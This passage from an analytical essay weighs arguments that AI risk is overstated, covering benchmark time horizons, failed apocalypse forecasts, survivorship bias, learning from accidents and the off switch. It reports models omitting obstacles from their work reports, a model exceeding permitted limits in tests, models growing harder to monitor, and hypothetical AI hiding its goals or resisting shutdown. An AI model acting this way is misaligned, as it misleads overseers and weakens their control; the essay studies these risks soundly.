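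Zitron's record should not count for much against careful sceptics. Luu chose him because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen, and angry certainty attracts readers whether or not it is accurate. Zitron may also be right that some AI companies are bad investments. But as Luu notes, other people could still use what AI can already do even if OpenAI and Anthropic both went bankrupt.

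### "Sceptics are always proved wrong"

After so many surprises, some people have adopted the opposite rule. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) that "we never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI." This is a sensible rule for taking precautions, because failing to notice a dangerous ability could do far more harm than preparing for one that a model lacks. But it is less reliable for predicting what AI will do. Bloom was sceptical and was right, as were forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by 2026, and *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly AI would improve.

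The new rule also depends on success on benchmarks carrying over to ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that most of it does not. METR is known for a chart of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. For the best model available on 1 September, a benchmark-based estimate gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. Naam compared this with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance on real tasks inside the companies. The benchmark figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on those tasks.

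Part of that gap exists because the companies' figures cover different models. When Naam matched the models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long for both. Naam attributes the gap largely to how researchers build benchmarks. A computer must be able to score each answer as right or wrong, so benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out much of the mess of real work.

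Critics objected that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. Naam would like to include Anthropic, but says the company has published less detailed data and made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the report that changed so many minds. The objection about impossible tasks could matter a great deal. If nobody could complete one task in five as written, no AI could score above 80 per cent, and even a very able AI would seem to have a tiny horizon at that level. But coping with badly specified tasks is part of most jobs.

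Naam says the gap is also widening. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, benchmark scores will become an increasingly poor guide to what AI can do at work.

Patel also cites figures from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among the researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much the companies rely on AI, not how good its work is. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor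 and colleagues. But a system that often fails can still save time if people can check its work quickly, so Naam could be right that AI is unreliable on long tasks and Patel could also be right that it is already speeding up research.

People who use AI at work also report a gap. One reader told Patel that he used AI every day in his job and saw nothing like the progress described in the essay. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models learn too poorly on the job to automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI first speeding up AI research, and the resulting systems then overcoming such weaknesses. If progress follows that order, most workers would see little of the change until late in the process, so their experience would be only weak evidence against the forecast. That makes it more important to measure what happens inside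 the AI companies.

Even seeing whether Kokotajlo or Erdil turns out to be right should not change an observer's view very much. If AI better than any human expert arrives through an intelligence explosion before 2029, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did. If it does not, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. Time horizons on real research tasks could provide evidence sooner and more often, especially if Anthropic published them in as much detail as OpenAI does. If those horizons began to grow as fast as the benchmark-based estimates, it would be much harder to call AI research an exception to what happened in mathematics.

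## "Predicted catastrophes do not happen, and faults get fixed"

Many people who expect AI to become very capable don't fear that it will wipe out humanity. They point out that every past prediction of civilisation's end has been wrong, and that engineers made aircraft safe by learning from crashes. They add that if an AI system did misbehave, somebody could switch it off.

### A century of predicted apocalypses

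Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly from the air. Bombers did destroy many cities, but the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Within about a decade, Hiroshima had more people than before the war.

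Landau-Taylor thinks later scares followed a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Activists and journalists then announce, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen soon. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest, usually though nobody has refuted the original argument. He accuses people who warn about AI of making the same leap from "possible" to "soon". Writing in April 2026, he said the technology did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation. A mathematician at Anthropic has since used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim that very capable AI is coming soon now has much better support. The proof doesn't show that such AI would be dangerous.

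The failed predictions also failed in different ways.

| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Bombing will end European civilisation | Bombers destroyed cities, and people rebuilt them |
| Overpopulation will cause mass famine in the 1970s | Food production grew faster than population |
| Industrial chemicals will destroy the ozone layer | Governments banned the chemicals |
| Computers will fail on 1 January 2000 | Programmers repaired many of them in time |
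| Nuclear war will cause a worldwide famine | No such war has happened |

Only Ehrlich's famine forecast was a plain false alarm. The ozone layer is the clearest case of a disaster that people prevented. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to phase them out. A team led by NASA scientists later simulated a world without that treaty, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

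The Y2K computer problem is a less clear case. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that spent much less also had few problems, so some of the work was probably unnecessary, but programmers corrected many real faults.

When people act on a warning and prevent a disaster, the record of warnings looks less accurate than it was. Suppose experts issue 20 warnings, five of them about real dangers, and people act in time to prevent four of the five disasters. Someone who counts only the disasters that happened will conclude that one warning in 20 was right, when the true figure was one in four.

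The predicted nuclear famine would follow a war that hasn't happened, so the prediction remains untested. Landau-Taylor thinks the evidence is against it, because smoke from large fires has not behaved as the models predicted. Other researchers disagree. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food that famine after a war between America and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Eight decades without such a war also don't show that the risk was tiny. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

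### Prophecy, plague or invasion

How much the record counts against AI risk depends on which past warnings AI risk resembles. Some writers compare it to religious prophecies of apocalypse, which have almost never come true. *The AI Messiah*, a 2022 post by Ryan Briggs on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens it to the prophecy that a godlike being is coming soon, and that people will live in paradise if they prepare properly and perish if they don't. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) matches AI scenarios to the stages of a religious apocalypse, from disillusionment with the world through prophecy and tribulation to a final crisis.

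One commenter answered Briggs with three other comparisons. A physicist in 1942 might have warned that atomic weapons were coming, and a doctor in January 2020 might have warned that a new disease could kill millions. In 1519 a scout might have told the Aztec emperor that strangers had landed in giant boats. The emperor's priests had a terrible forecasting record, but Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed his capital two years later.

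Briggs replied that he had only meant to point out the resemblance, not to talk anyone out of worrying about AI. The same commenter suggested that people may be fitting a real danger into a story they already know. If so, readers would have most reason to doubt the parts that match the old story, such as a single decisive moment that leads to paradise or extinction, and less reason to doubt that powerful AI could cause serious harm in slower and messier ways.

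Some people instead compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species. Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans reaching Europe, and many large animals died out after people arrived in Australia and the Americas, though researchers still debate how much of this people caused. This alarming comparison assumes that AI will compete with people for its own ends, while the Y2K comparison assumes that any problem will be an ordinary fault that programmers can find. In both cases, the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of comparison.

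In 2024, Scott Alexander objected on Astral Codex Ten to arguing from a single example. He had read a thread in which someone argued that AI would be fine because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. He replied that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He said that to generalize from coffee, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had counted. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake when it cites Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as if that showed superintelligence is possible.

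### The problem of survivorship

Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* therefore argues that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job," and that the record of failed predictions should not reassure anyone.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put this idea into mathematical form. Let P be the chance that a giant volcano erupts in a given million years, and Q the chance that humans survive if it does. Among planets that still have people, the share with an eruption in their past is

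PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P at 50 per cent and Q at 10 per cent, the volcano erupts on 500 of 1,000 planets, and people survive on only 50 of those 500. Adding the 500 planets where it does not erupt, 550 planets still have people, and one in 11 of those has had an eruption. Survivors who took one in 11 as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the event gets deadlier. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should put no confidence in estimates based on history. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no survivor could have seen.

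In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts this arithmetic but argues that people can still take the historical record at face value. Dangerous planets have fewer survivors, so people's long survival is itself evidence that their planet is fairly safe, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods of a million years and find one eruption. The probability of that history, including their own survival, is

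11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × Q.

Q, their chance of surviving the one eruption, does not depend on P, so it cancels out when they compare values of P. The history is about 72 times as probable if P is one in 11 as if P is one in two. They should therefore believe that P is close to one in 11, which is what they would have concluded by counting.

Thomas also imagines a Martian watching the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so it would reasonably treat humanity's long survival as a sign that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth has the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same conclusion. By contrast, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their age, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people at random and they had all reached 100, he would have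 learned a lot.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about the paper, Rose (2024) found the argument persuasive. Commenters who worked through examples found that a true anthropic shadow would need an unusual rule about which other observers people should compare themselves with, and they knew of nobody who had defended such a rule.

If Thomas is right, survivorship bias is a poor reason to ignore humanity's long record of survival. Our species is about 200,000 years old. Surviving that long is roughly a million times more probable if the annual risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. Survivorship bias also can't explain why predictions of smaller disasters failed, because many people would have survived a famine or a flooded city and reported it.

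But there were no machines more capable than people during those 200,000 years, so this evidence bears on volcanoes and asteroids and not on AI. Thomas notes that we have little to go on when judging the risk of a new kind of catastrophe. Even for old dangers, direct observation can be better evidence than a long record. Astronomers now estimate the danger from asteroids mainly by searching for them, and rely less on dating craters.

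### Learning from accidents

Commercial aviation is a good example of a dangerous technology that people made safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that from 1968 to 1977, passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a plane. From 2018 to 2022, the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million.

Much of the improvement came from studying failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly changed its cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Designers of later aircraft used the findings.

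Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar for AI. In passages the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that a system would have to prove itself reliable in less important work long before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. A system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail these tests. Developers could also audit systems before release and monitor them in use, so that people could step in when necessary.

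Learning from accidents depends on four premises.

| Premise | Aviation | AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can see the failure | Yes, and flight recorders preserve the evidence | Often, but models sometimes leave problems out of their reports |
| The damage stays local | Usually one aircraft | Not always, because millions of people use the same model |
| People survive to learn from it | The industry survives every crash | Yes so far, but not if people permanently lost control |
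| Repair comes before the next failure | Usually | Often, but developers release new models every few months |

The last of these does not always hold, even in aviation. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing began correcting the software responsible, but a second 737 MAX crashed for the same reason five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

AI companies have found and corrected many faults. In July 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours before the company took it down. The AI Futures Project cites the episode as evidence that companies do not test as carefully as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. That is fair, but the episode is also a good example of learning from mistakes, because the fault was obvious and the company fixed it quickly.

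*GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also describes a test that OpenAI built from a real failure involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test checks whether a model stays within its permitted limits when its task is difficult or impossible. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48 per cent of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is progress, but a clean result doesn't prove that the fault is gone, because a model that fails once in 100 attempts still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row.

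Other faults are harder to see. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions, but a customer who received a confident report that didn't mention the missing file might not have noticed anything wrong. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes the related point that a model can do better on safety tests while becoming harder to monitor.

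Software faults can also spread much further than a crash. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The company withdrew the update in under two hours, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians spent days repairing machines by hand.

The most serious disagreement is over whether people would survive the failures they need to learn from. Suppose engineers need to see 20 serious failures before they know how to make a technology safe. If each failure has a 1 per cent chance of being beyond recovery, they have an 82 per cent chance of getting through all 20. At 5 per cent each, that chance falls to 36 per cent. No plane crash could have ended aviation, so the industry could learn from hundreds of them. But the AI Futures Project fears that people will get "exactly one chance" with the biggest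 risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that smaller failures will come first and teach people what they need to know. That is plausible for incompetence, since a system that lacks common sense will show it in easy jobs, but less plausible for a system that understands what its testers want and has different goals, because it would have good reason to do well in those jobs. The AI Futures Project compares this to espionage. Good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency must also ask whether its own staff are working for the enemy. The group supports monitoring as a way to buy time while AI is still close to human ability, but doubts that it will be enough later. Nobody has shown that today's models have hidden goals of their own, so this part of the argument is still about future systems.

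### Switching it off

The off switch was an early answer to worries about intelligent machines. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested that people might keep thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". An off switch is still a good answer for most software. It works if the operators notice the problem, can act, and can manage without the system.

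Some evidence suggests that people can still intervene. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the American government got Anthropic's Fable and Mythos withdrawn in June 2026, and the model returned in July with the government involved. This shows that the authorities can get even a leading model taken off the market. But getting a cooperative company to withdraw a product is much easier than stopping a system that resists, or one that a company is secretly running for its own research.

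Some models cannot be shut down centrally. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computers can copy and run it, and nobody can recall every copy. The AI Futures Project expects companies' private models to become dangerous well before published ones do, which would leave some time to prepare.

Faults may be getting harder to notice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that these models are becoming harder to oversee.

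Dependence builds up less noticeably. An operator should switch a system off if the expected harm from leaving it on is greater than the cost of stopping. Suppose a fault could cause $50 billion of damage. If stopping the system costs $1 million, it is worth doing even when the chance of that damage is only 1 in 50,000. Once a whole industry relies on the system and stopping costs $1 billion, the chance must be at least 1 in 50. The switch still works, but the damage must be a thousand times more likely to justify using it. Hospitals and banks can limit their dependence by keeping other systems ready and practising without AI, as airline pilots practise landing with a failed engine. That costs money, and the expense will look more wasteful the longer nothing goes wrong.

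A very capable system might also try to stop people from switching it off, even if it did not fear death, because it could not achieve most goals, however harmless, once it was off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a possible remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They imagined a robot that wants whatever a person wants but isn't sure what that is.

Say the robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead at once, the expected benefit is

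0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the robot lets the person decide, and the person stops only harmful plans, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. But if it becomes certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by asking. And if the person wrongly stops one good plan in five, asking lowers the expected benefit from 10 to 8. The remedy depends on the robot staying unsure and the person judging well. Developers would also have to build a system that aims for what people want, which is the problem they were trying to solve.

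### Evidence that would change people's minds

Another year without an AI catastrophe should not change anyone's views much. People who trust the rebuttals expect such a year. Most people who fear AI expect it too, because they think the danger comes from systems more capable than today's.

The faults that companies find are more informative. Independent inspectors could record each serious fault, whether tests or users found it first, and how long it took to fix. If tests caught nearly all of these faults before release, even as models became more capable, people who fear AI would have good reason to worry less. If users kept finding serious faults that had been present for months, or if fixed faults kept returning in new models, people who trust trial and error should doubt that it will work for stronger systems. A confirmed case of a model hiding a fault from its developers during ordinary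 work would be much stronger evidence of danger than another chatbot giving embarrassing answers.

Companies and governments could test the off switch by holding drills. A regulator would give a hospital, a bank or an AI company an unannounced order to stop using a system, then measure how long the shutdown took and what stopped working. Quick, uneventful drills would support the rebuttal, but it would be much weaker if operators began asking for exemptions because they could no longer manage without the system.
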